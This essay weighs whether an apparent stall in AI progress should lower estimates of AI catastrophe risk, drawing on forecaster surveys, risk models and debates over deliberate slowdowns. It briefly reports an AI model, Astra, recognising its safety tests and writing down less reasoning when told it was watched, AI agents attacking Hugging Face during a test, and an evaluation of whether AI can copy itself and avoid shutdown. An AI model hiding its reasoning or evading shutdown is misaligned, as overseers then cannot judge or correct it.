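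Marcus, who has argued more loudly than almost anyone that progress has stalled, also expects AI to need something more than language models, probably including the explicit rules and symbols that earlier AI researchers used. In his 2026 post *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he blames people who predicted imminent AGI for making AI companies rich and governments covetous. Yet he largely agrees with Toner on preparation. He refers to the time "when true AGI does arrive" and wants society to work much harder on AI safety, writing, "Even if we have 10-20 years, it's not a lot."

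The same distinction affects how to read surveys of researchers. Brookings cites a March 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The question covered only current approaches, so a researcher could agree with the majority and still expect somebody to find another route by 2040. She would treat a plateau in language models as evidence about which method will work, but only as weak evidence that none will.

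A stall could also cause a long delay indirectly. If investors lost faith in language models, they might stop paying for the computers and researchers that any new method would need. Dangerous AI might then not arrive until after 2100, even though no law of nature prevented it from arriving sooner. Someone who thinks this is likely should give a stall more weight than it gets in the table's "delay only" row.

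Some people argue that AI capability has a ceiling. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, whom Brookings also cites, thinks that general intelligence requires sentience and that language models have no mechanism for it. But Russell's fear depends on how effectively a machine pursues an objective, not on whether it feels anything. He also criticises a report from AI100, a long-running study of the field, which said that superhuman robots were probably not possible. He objects that the report gave no argument and asks what evidence could show that no physical system outperforms the human brain. He is right that one year of slow progress couldn't show this.

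LeCun and Marcus disagree about how risky advanced AI would be if it were built. *ASI existential risk* quotes LeCun as saying that superintelligent AI "will be under our control", and Ng as saying that he doesn't see how it could lead to human extinction. Someone who believes this has little reason to worry however fast AI improves, and a stall gives them no further reason to relax. Like LeCun, Marcus expects AGI to arrive late, but he worries much more about whether people will be ready for it.

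A 2023 experiment suggests that people disagree mostly about conditional risk, the chance of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. Both groups thought that powerful AI, defined as AI that outperforms people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of mental work, would probably arrive by 2100. The median estimate was 88 per cent among the worried participants and 90 per cent among the sceptics. But the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent.

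Dividing each group's estimate of the risk by its estimate of the chance that powerful AI arrives gives a rough conditional risk of 23 per cent for the worried group and 0.13 per cent for the sceptics. If a severe stall persuaded everyone to halve the probability of powerful AI this century, the worried group's risk estimate would fall to about 10 per cent and the sceptics' to 0.06 per cent, so the worried group's would still be more than 150 times higher. This calculation is crude because the sceptics expected a long gap between powerful AI and AI that could displace humanity. Their median date for that displacement was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. Some sceptics argued that AI would need great physical abilities as well as mental ones, or that a long tail of tasks would still need people.

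The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, and progress in many AI abilities was not very important to either group. One of the strongest candidates was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The worried participants would worry less if years of progress went by without such abilities appearing, but they did not name slow progress as good news. Even the answer to this question would be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups. The researchers chose the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, so the results can't represent experts in general, but they do show that people can agree about arrival this century and still disagree enormously about the risk.

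The disagreement shrank when the participants considered a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very miserable within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. The sceptics placed much of the danger after 2100. A delay beyond that date would lower the risk this century, but for anyone who cares about people in later centuries, it would only postpone the danger.

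### Whether 8 per cent calls for less action than 10

Even if a stall lowers total risk from 10 per cent to 8, it isn't obvious that anybody should act differently. Bengio and others argue that an AI catastrophe would be bad enough to justify precautions even when its probability is low. Price (2023), a philosopher who used to help run a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, sets out the reasoning most fully in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. He argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

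Price borrows two everyday examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many patients with healthy hearts as possible heart attack cases, because missing a real heart attack is much worse. Courts let some guilty people go free because convicting an innocent person is worse. In both cases, the burden of proof depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Price concludes that people who want to set aside the risk from AI need much stronger evidence than people who want to take it seriously.

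He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. With about 100,000 flights a day and roughly three serious accidents a year, that rate is around 1 in 10 million per flight. A risk of 8 per cent is 800,000 times as high. The comparison is loose, because one figure is for a single flight and the other for a whole century, but both 8 and 10 per cent would still be far above a limit a thousand times higher than his.

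Price also considers the Pascal's mugging objection, which is that if tiny probabilities of enormous harm count, anybody can demand almost anything by inventing a big enough disaster. He accepts the worry as reasonable in general but says it doesn't apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. Even the sceptics' 0.12 per cent is about 1 in 830. One sceptic told the Forecasting Research Institute that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25 per cent chance.

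These estimates could be badly wrong, since nobody has data on how often civilisations survive building AI. Price replies that people often have to act on rough judgements. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100. NASA had no large trials to settle the matter, but it still had to decide whether to launch.

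A risk above some threshold deserves serious attention, but how much to give up to reduce it depends on its size. Suppose a safety programme would remove a tenth of whatever risk there is. It would lower total risk by 1 percentage point if the risk is 10 per cent, and by 0.8 points if the risk is 8 per cent, so its benefit is a fifth smaller after the stall. Both figures justify cheap precautions, such as hiring more safety researchers. They may not both justify halting the development of a technology that might cure diseases, because a halt would sacrifice far more. Somebody who thought a halt only just worthwhile at 10 per cent should oppose it at 8.

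### Competing priorities

Price's bar is so low that other dangers, including pandemics and nuclear war, pass it easily. Governments can't give all of them unlimited attention, which is a better objection than the claim that the risk is too small to matter. In July 2025 Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued that policymakers and researchers should give most of their time to more urgent harms from AI, especially while resources were becoming scarcer. It repeated Ng's remark about Mars and said there was still "plenty of time" to make superintelligence safe. But it expected that developers would eventually have to face the danger, and it wanted research to continue on the ways existing models do things their makers never intended.

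Price argues that governments can deal with near and distant risks together, and that treating them as rivals is inefficient. He quotes Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who point out that today's decisions about a technology can heavily constrain later ones. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy go further and deny that the two kinds of risk compete for limited resources. They are right that some work helps with both, and Brookings agrees that studying the faults of current models might give clues to later dangers. But a researcher who spends this year on AI that deceives its users can't also spend it on AI that discriminates against some job applicants, and a minister has time for only a few bills.

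When resources are limited, the risk of catastrophe by a given date matters a good deal. In the example, the stall halved the risk of catastrophe by 2035. If a government has to choose between a safeguard against catastrophe in the next few years and help for people whom AI is harming now, that drop is a legitimate reason to move some money to helping them. It is a much weaker reason to postpone a treaty that may take 20 years to negotiate. The safest work to postpone is work that people could do quickly, and could do better once they know what dangerous AI looks like.

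Besides its general point about competing priorities, however, Brookings relied on the claim that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even as well as an ordinary human technician. The success rates that OpenAI has since reported for its research agents don't show that they match a technician, but they are some evidence that agents are getting close. A reader who accepted the argument about competing priorities in 2025 because there seemed to be plenty of time should be less sure of it now.

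## Whether a slowdown buys time that lowers the risk

Safety advocates' second reply to talk of a stall is that slower progress is a relief because it gives people longer to prepare. This is hard to reconcile with their first reply, because if the danger depended only on what AI can eventually do, a slower pace would be no reason for relief.

The two replies are compatible if a slowdown hardly changes the chance that somebody eventually builds dangerous AI but lowers the chance that such AI causes a catastrophe once built. It could do the latter by giving people more time to prepare. An advocate who reasons this way should lower her estimate of total risk if the slowdown is real, and critics can fairly ask by how much.

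### What a year of waiting is worth

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) is one of the few attempts to estimate how the arrival date of superintelligence affects the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause, including AI. It starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that AI has about a 10 per cent chance of causing such a catastrophe this century, assuming that people put serious effort into preventing it. McAleese thinks the risk would have been much higher if somebody had built superintelligence in 2022. He suggests it might have been 90 per cent or more with no safety research at all, but settles on 50 per cent because researchers had already done some.

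He then supposes that each year of alignment research, meaning work on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, lowers the risk by one percentage point. On that assumption, the risk would be 40 per cent for a superintelligence built in 2032 and 30 per cent for one built in 2042. Getting the risk close to zero would take about 50 years.

McAleese guesses that safety research will progress roughly linearly, on the assumption that opposing effects roughly balance. Researchers will probably solve the easier problems first, which would slow later progress. But the field is growing, and its experiments should become more relevant as today's AI comes to resemble the AI that could cause a catastrophe.

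In his model, waiting also leaves people exposed for longer to other dangers that a well-behaved superintelligence could protect them from. To work out how much this matters, he uses Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike, builds up with each year that humanity remains vulnerable to it. A step risk comes with a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and doesn't grow just because the transition is late.

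The state risks are small. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe per century at about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, the same for climate change, and 1 in 10,000 for all natural dangers together. McAleese adds up the state risks and gets about 0.003 percentage points a year. A year's delay would therefore remove roughly 300 times as much risk as it added.

Other step risks are a stronger argument against waiting. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other dangerous technologies, including unforeseen ones, add up to about 8 per cent this century, nearly as much as his estimate for AI. If superintelligence came first and went well, it might protect humanity from these other risks. McAleese concludes that speeding up AI could lower total existential risk if the other risks are larger than the risk from AI, or are growing.

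Under McAleese's own rule, though, the value of a delay depends on how much each risk changes per year. Spread evenly over a century, 8 percentage points come to 0.08 a year, about a twelfth of what he thinks a year of research removes. But the real risk wouldn't be spread evenly. A delay that included the moment when engineered pandemics became cheap and easy to create could add several points at once, and a long delay is more likely to include such a moment than a short one. McAleese accepts something like this. If state risks were the only other risks, he thinks humanity could wait a thousand years, but with the other step risks included, he advises against waiting even hundreds.

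McAleese calls his inputs "very uncertain" but argues that an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough, because the risks differ so much in size. That holds for the state risks, which a year of research would still outweigh about thirtyfold if it removed only 0.1 points instead of 1. But it would barely outweigh the other step risks, at 0.1 points to 0.08. The model also can't show that added time lowers the risk from AI, since he assumes that it does. His line is based on years of research, so if a stall drove safety researchers out of the laboratories, each calendar year would reduce the risk by much less.

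### Why the extra time might be worth little

In December 2022, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts pointed out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that safety and policy work would continue during an extra year. She added that a year of eight billion people's time is a great deal of human effort even if they waste nearly all of it. Relations between countries change often enough that an agreement impossible this year might be possible next year. Public opinion can move even faster, as it did in February 2020 when the coronavirus spread, so one year might be enough to persuade people to allow several more.

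Grace also collected reasons for thinking that fast progress is safer. The best known involves an overhang, a stock of computing power or other inputs that builds up unused during a delay and makes a sudden jump possible later. Suppose language models stopped improving for five years while chips kept getting cheaper and companies kept building data centres. If somebody then found the missing method, they could run it on all the computing power that had built up. AI might gain in months abilities that would otherwise have taken years, and people would have had little practice with the stages in between. She writes that building what is possible as soon as it is possible probably makes progress smoother, which makes it harder for one group to get far ahead and gives everyone a more accurate idea of what AI can do.

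A related objection implies that a stall might not delay dangerous AI at all. Grace notes that if spending on hardware grows by a set amount each year whatever happens, pushing ahead now may only mean slower progress later. By the same reasoning, a stall now may only mean faster progress later. Powerful AI would then arrive on the same date, but people would have spent more of the wait with weak systems, from which they can learn less.

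How much overhang a stall creates depends on its cause. Unused inputs accumulate if ideas run out while investment continues, but much less accumulates if investors lose patience and stop buying chips. The two episodes of 2024 and 2025 probably left little overhang, because companies at the time were short of computing power and easily found uses for what they had.

McAleese worries more about how many people could make the jump than about the jump itself. Once one rich company can afford to build superintelligence, falling hardware prices let more and more laboratories afford it too. Some would have no money for a safety team, small ones would be harder for inspectors to find, and a larger number of laboratories would have more trouble agreeing on anything. In the worst case, anyone with a personal computer could build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Grace quotes, guessed that within two years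 of the first actor becoming able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. He argued that if the leading companies all held back, they would only postpone the deadline.

If the leading AI company stalls, its lead can shrink even if hardware doesn't get cheaper, because its rivals keep advancing until they reach the same obstacle. A company with an eight-month lead can spend some of that time testing a dangerous new model, but once its rivals catch up, it can't do so without falling behind.

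Grace's remaining objection is that safety research may work better on more advanced AI. If people can delay progress only so much, they should perhaps save the delay for later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a strong version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He writes that the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anybody to a significant extent. He compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He considers current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong.

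Amodei's company would have lost a great deal from a pause in 2023, and his argument covers only one use of the time. Governments could have spent it training inspectors or negotiating with one another, and neither requires a model that can lie. More advanced models can also be harder to study. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that somebody was reading it. Still, Amodei is probably right that a year of laboratory research is worth more now than it was in 2023, so the value of a stall depends on how capable AI is when it happens. Researchers would have had working agents to examine if progress had stalled at the level of GPT-5, but mostly theory if it had stalled at GPT-3.

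Grace finds all of these objections plausible but also "plausibly wrong", and doesn't claim to have settled any of them. She answers more generally that people often treat a limited obstacle as if it were total. A temporary delay can still be worth something, and a rule that misses some dangerous projects can still stop others.

Complacency could do more damage than any of these. McAleese and Grace both assume that people keep working on the problem during the delay. Yet news that makes people feel they have more time also makes the problem seem less urgent, so donors may fund other causes, ministers may drop a bill, and researchers who expected to study AI safety may choose another career. Complacency could begin within a week of a disappointing launch, whether or not progress had slowed, while an overhang needs years of continued investment to become dangerous.

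### Whether slow adoption already provides the time

Some critics think the world has plenty of time even if AI keeps improving quickly. The best case for this comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the sceptics who analysed the debate over scaling in 2024. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of their joint work, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". On preparing for catastrophic risks, he says "we have work to do but we're on track".

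They expect a long delay between an ability appearing in a laboratory and its changing the world, because products, working habits and regulation all have to catch up. Part of the delay comes from testing. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra summarises Narayanan's view that systems such as self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to learn from failures in real conditions. Developers must wait for that experience to accumulate, and customers may not want to use the systems while they are still being tested.

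If that is right, people will discover most of AI's faults while it still has little responsibility. A hospital that tries an AI system on appointment letters will find out how it goes wrong long before anyone considers letting it prescribe drugs. Slow adoption would then bring much of the benefit that safety advocates hope for from a slowdown, in every field at once and without anyone having to agree to it. GPT-5's reception would also be nearly irrelevant, because the argument is about how institutions change and would hold however capable the model was.

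The argument is much weaker for misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept. They write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that attackers can do damage without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. A criminal breaking into a power company doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. For misuse, they argue instead that society can become resilient enough to withstand attacks.

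Their main example is software that finds security flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed people for years and are free to download, but defenders used them too and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Governments didn't have to ban anything. For biology, they recommend stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials, since an attacker needs more than information. They admit that the early internet was painful, when 15-year-olds could take down major websites, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

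Resilience takes time to build, so their case for it makes a slowdown more valuable. But they doubt that governments can create one by restricting access to AI. Freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, so they think restrictions can gain "a few months" at most. They fear that trying for more would require ever greater control over research.

Slow adoption also does little to reduce dangers inside the companies that build AI. Anthropic and OpenAI use their own models in research long before hospitals or banks do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an OpenAI test, so the attack didn't depend on any customer adopting them.

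AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both the premise that advanced AI will spread slowly and the conclusion that people shouldn't prepare for risks that aren't immediate. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier inventions. The second reply is a stronger objection to lowering concern, because it applies even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about speed. Gradual disempowerment, for instance, would happen through the slow institutional adoption they describe.

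Having time doesn't guarantee that people will watch for the right problems, either. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI companions and the delusions some users developed with flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections didn't materialise. Their thesis is a good reason to lower the conditional risk from accidents in hospitals, banks and other careful institutions, but a much weaker reason to lower the risk from attackers or from AI that helps build its own successor.

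### An accidental stall and a chosen slowdown

Progress was fast when Amodei asked the industry to slow down in September 2026. He thought that "an extra year or two" of alignment research before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wanted time for more careful operations, testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. A deliberate slowdown like this differs from the stalls people thought they saw in 2024 and 2025, though with either one, models would reach those levels later.

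In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, says that developing AI safely depends on three abilities: making new levels of AI safe, judging how risky the next step is, and holding back when necessary. A deliberate slowdown exercises the third ability. An accidental stall does not, so companies may be no better at holding back when progress resumes than they were before.

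People who slow down on purpose can choose to do so when models are most useful to study, and they can make the next step depend on passing a safety test. An unplanned stall ends when somebody, perhaps the least careful company, finds a way past the obstacle.

The one advantage of an accidental stall is that it can provide evidence about the limits of AI. In the three-period example, total risk fell after a stall mostly because it became more likely that dangerous AI won't arrive this century. If companies are holding back deliberately, slow progress isn't evidence of such a limit, so all of the benefit has to come from being better prepared.

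An accidental stall also affects everyone who depends on the same methods, whereas a deliberate slowdown affects only those who join it. Grace uses a simple game to show why this matters. Two players each decide whether to build powerful AI, and a player who builds it loses 1 point. If either builds it, there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster in which both lose 10 points. If there is no disaster and only one player built it, that player takes 10 points from the other.

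| | The other player holds back | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

The figures are your expected points. Each player does best by copying the other, so both will hold back if each expects the other to, and both will build if each expects the other to build. Grace made up the numbers, and if the chance of disaster were low enough, building would always be the better choice. She argues that competition doesn't automatically make a slowdown irrational.

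American officials worry most about competition from China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese AI about six or seven months behind American AI, and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American ones. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that have already worked, so they would lose some of that help if American companies slowed down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks the United States could slow down without losing its lead, because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. These estimates weaken the claim that any American slowdown would give China the lead, but they don't show that the American lead would survive a slowdown of many years.

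Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how long a slowdown would need to last. By McAleese's estimate, a year or two would lower the risk by only one or two percentage points. Amodei must think research is far more productive now than McAleese assumed. That is possible, because McAleese was writing before the models that Amodei calls a gold mine existed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and rejected a full stop as neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland (2026) replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown", which is much longer than America's lead and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as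 possible and governments to negotiate during the pause.

Neither Amodei nor Lifland has a measurement of how quickly research lowers the risk. Amodei runs a company that profits from continued AI development, while Lifland's group has warned for years about going too fast.

The delays anyone has agreed to are much shorter than a year. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The company also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training a new leading model before using it for research on improving later ones.

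Lifland ran such measures through his group's model. The six-week postponement would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates this. Research continues in the meantime, so the company can presumably start the postponed run with better methods, which is a small overhang. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout a takeoff, would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which in the model delays the superhuman AI researcher by about two months and the white-collar AI by three and a half to five months.

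These are middle values from wide ranges, and the model comes from the group whose forecasts moved by years within months. Still, they suggest that the length of a pause can be a poor guide to how much delay it causes. The mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that Amodei's plan would slow AI development much. In September he compared it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 kilometres an hour instead of 90. After seeing the details, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

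### When a stall leaves the risk unchanged

The three-period example shows how bad the side effects of a delay would have to be to cancel its benefits. Before the news of a stall, the woman in the example gave dangerous AI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2035 and a 40 per cent chance of arriving later this century. Afterwards she gave these 20 and 50 per cent. Her conditional risk for early arrival was 15 per cent. Suppose she is unsure about the conditional risk for later arrival and calls it r. Then, in percentage points:

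Total risk before the news = 0.4 × 15 + 0.4 × r = 6 + 0.4r

Total risk after the news = 0.2 × 15 + 0.5 × r = 3 + 0.5r

The stall leaves her total risk unchanged when 0.1r = 3, so r = 30 per cent, which means she thinks later arrival is twice as dangerous as early arrival. The stall lowers her total risk if r is below 30 per cent and raises it if r is above.

| Conditional risk for later arrival | Total risk before the news | Total risk after the news |
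|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 8% |
| 15% | 12% | 10.5% |
| 30% | 18% | 18% |
| 40% | 22% | 23% |

The factor of two arises because early arrival lost 20 percentage points while later arrival gained only 10, and the other 10 went to "not this century". Each point that moved to later arrival would therefore have to be twice as dangerous as before to make up for the 10 that did not. If the news suggested only a delay, all 20 points would move to later arrival, and the break-even figure would drop to 15 per cent, the same as the risk for early arrival. That figure also applies to a deliberate slowdown that moved 20 points, since it provides no evidence of a ceiling.

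Someone who believes that later arrival is at least twice as dangerous has to think that overhang and the growing number of builders outweigh decades of safety research and experience. That could be true, but it is a strong claim, and McAleese's line runs the other way, with later arrival being less dangerous.

The calculation assumes that the news didn't change her view of how dangerous later arrival would be. But a stall could itself make later arrival more dangerous by causing complacency. Suppose she originally gave later arrival a conditional risk of 10 per cent, for a total risk of 10 per cent, and the stall then persuades governments and donors to lose interest. If r is the new conditional risk of later arrival, in per cent, her total is now 3 + 0.5r, which returns to 10 per cent if r rises to 14. The benefit therefore disappears if later arrival becomes somewhat more dangerous than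 she had expected, even if it isn't twice as dangerous as early arrival. Whether a stall is good news depends partly on how people behave when they think one has begun.

### How people used the time from 2024 to 2026

The years since November 2024 offer a rough test. AI progress didn't really slow down, so nobody gained any extra time, but many people believed for months at a stretch that they had.

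Safety research had a long way to go when reports of a slowdown began. In December 2024, a month after the first reports that AI progress had hit a wall, Karnofsky (2024) wrote in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that a mature understanding of AI's risks and how to reduce them "could easily take decades". He therefore wanted companies to publish rough safety commitments and improve them as they learned, as they would with early versions of a product. Many of these commitments were promises to put certain protections in place if a model could do something dangerous.

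Two years later, researchers have far more to study, including real agents that misbehaved in ways nobody intended. Independent evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it has moved more than 100 people from developing AI's abilities to alignment and security, and fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. But nearly all of these changes date from autumn 2026, after people had become alarmed, and the number of repairs doesn't show how much safer the company is.

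Meanwhile, the models have become too capable for some of the methods used to check them. Rodriguez says the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway, although it had earlier paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security. She blames competition. A company that holds back risks losing customers and researchers to its rivals, and OpenAI said in its 2025 safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. McAleese's rule would take two percentage points off the risk for these two years of research, but nobody has a way to check whether the risk fell by that much, stayed the same or rose.

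American lawmakers achieved less, and in 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei opposed the ban that June, arguing that AI was advancing "too head-spinningly fast", and that attorneys general from both parties also opposed it. Republicans made the proposal almost three months before GPT-5 launched, so disappointment with GPT-5 that August can't have created the wish to block regulation.

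It did not stop every law either. In September 2025, less than two months after the launch, California required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that they were still waiting for concrete federal action on transparency and auditing, even though people on both sides of the debate supported it. They blame decades of accumulated procedure and too many opportunities to block a decision. In June 2026 Amodei compared the slowness of politics to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in Tolkien's novels who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Both explanations would apply whether officials thought AI progress was fast or slow.

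There is little direct evidence that talk of a stall weakened policy. After GPT-5 came out, Krishnan dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent, and such beliefs may have encouraged the push to export American AI. But the administration already disliked regulation, and officials may have used GPT-5 to justify what they already planned to do. Showing that the perceived stall made a difference would require finding a policy that officials supported before August 2025 and dropped because of disappointment with GPT-5.

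The response when people became frightened again is better evidence for complacency. In the second half of 2026, the White House persuaded leading companies to sign a voluntary accord that recommended evaluators and similar measures, and Amodei published principles for a law that would let the government block dangerous training. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban AI too powerful for people to control. China, however, called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

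This burst of activity suggests that officials do more when AI seems to be advancing fast, which is when they have the least time. But the attack on Hugging Face also happened in 2026, as did the appearance of direct evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. Either might have led governments to act even if everyone had thought progress was slow, so the sequence of events can't show whether governments were responding to the perceived speed of progress or to alarming news.

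## Whether concern that rises with fast progress must fall with slow progress

Many safety advocates became more worried when AI seemed to speed up in 2023 and again in 2026. In between, several said a slow year was no reason to drop the subject. Critics can reasonably suspect them of counting only the news that supports their view. A simple rule of probability provides a test for this, which critics must also pass.

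### How the test works

The woman in the three-period example is waiting to hear whether AI progress has stalled. If hearing that it hasn't stalled would raise her estimate of the risk, then hearing that it has stalled must lower her estimate. If either answer would raise it, she knows today that her estimate will be higher tomorrow, so she should raise it now.

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule "conservation of expected evidence". *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, notes that it is also known as the law of total expectation. It requires today's probability to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after the news, weighted by how likely each piece of news is:

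P(catastrophe) = P(stall) × P(catastrophe | stall) + P(no stall) × P(catastrophe | no stall)

In 1631 the priest Friedrich Spee, who had heard the confessions of condemned witches, described judges who broke the rule. They took an accused woman's fear as proof of guilt, but they also took calm as proof, because witches supposedly put on a bold front.

The woman in the example does better because she also works out what her estimate should be if she doesn't hear about a stall. She started with a total risk of 10 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of hearing about a stall, and hearing about one lowered her estimate to 8 per cent. Her chance of not hearing about one was 80 per cent if dangerous AI is coming by 2035, 50 per cent if it is coming later this century and 40 per cent if it isn't coming this century. She multiplies these by her original probabilities to get 0.32, 0.20 and 0.08, then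 divides each result by their sum, 0.60, to get 53, 33 and 13 per cent. With conditional risks of 15, 10 and 0 per cent, her total risk is then about 11.3 per cent.

| News | Probability of the news | Risk by 2035 | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 40% | 3% | 8% |
| No stall | 60% | 8% | 11.3% |
| Weighted average | | 6% | 10% |

The stall lowers her total by two points, while its absence raises it by only 1.3. The less likely outcome has to change her estimate more, because the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, must average 10 per cent. This matters most for people who were nearly certain of rapid progress. Suppose an advocate also starts at 10 per cent but is 90 per cent sure that progress will stay fast, and that a fast year would raise her estimate only to 10.5 per cent. A stall, to which she gives a 10 per cent chance, must then lower it to 5.5 per cent,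 because 0.9 × 10.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 10.

### What each side owes

An advocate therefore can't claim that slow progress is irrelevant to a risk and also that fast progress increases the same risk. She can make these claims about two different risks, because the pace of progress can change her estimate of the risk by a given date without changing her estimate of the total risk. But if she responds to a disappointing model by pointing to total risk, she can't then present an impressive one as proof that total risk has risen.

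The rule doesn't determine which pace of progress should raise concern. Someone who worries mainly about overhang, the computing power that piles up during a stall, might find a stall more frightening than steady growth, in which case steady growth has to lower her concern. She could even coherently fear both a stall and a sprint, which leaves no time to prepare, as long as some pace in between would lower her estimate of the risk.

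Critics who became less concerned because of an apparent stall should likewise become more concerned if they learn that there was none. A critic who lowered his estimate from 10 per cent to 8 and then learned that progress had been fast all along should use the "no stall" row of the table and raise his estimate to 11.3 per cent, which is higher than where he began. Someone who started at 1 per cent and reasoned in the same proportions would move from 0.8 to 1.13 per cent, so the revision need not turn a critic into an advocate.

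If a real stall later ends, the delay it caused remains, so he can keep some of the reduction in his estimate of the risk by a given date. But the woman's estimate of total risk fell mostly because progress might have hit a ceiling, and renewed progress would reverse much of that fall.

The test is hard to apply to public figures because few of them write down their probabilities beforehand. Anyone can claim afterwards that she expected a fast year or that a slow one was uninformative. Other news can also change how worried people are. A person who became more worried in the summer of 2026 may have been reacting to the attack on Hugging Face rather than to the pace of progress. Repeated surveys avoid the first problem because they record probabilities before anyone knows what comes next.

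### Researchers' dates and researchers' fears

The longest series comes from AI Impacts. Katja Grace led the surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. This definition sets a more demanding standard than AGI as used here.

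Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the latest survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 but published only in September 2026.

| Survey | Date by which machine intelligence has an even chance | Median probability of extinction or a similar outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% (for an "extremely bad" outcome) |
| 2022 | 2059 | 5% |
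| 2023 | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 10% |

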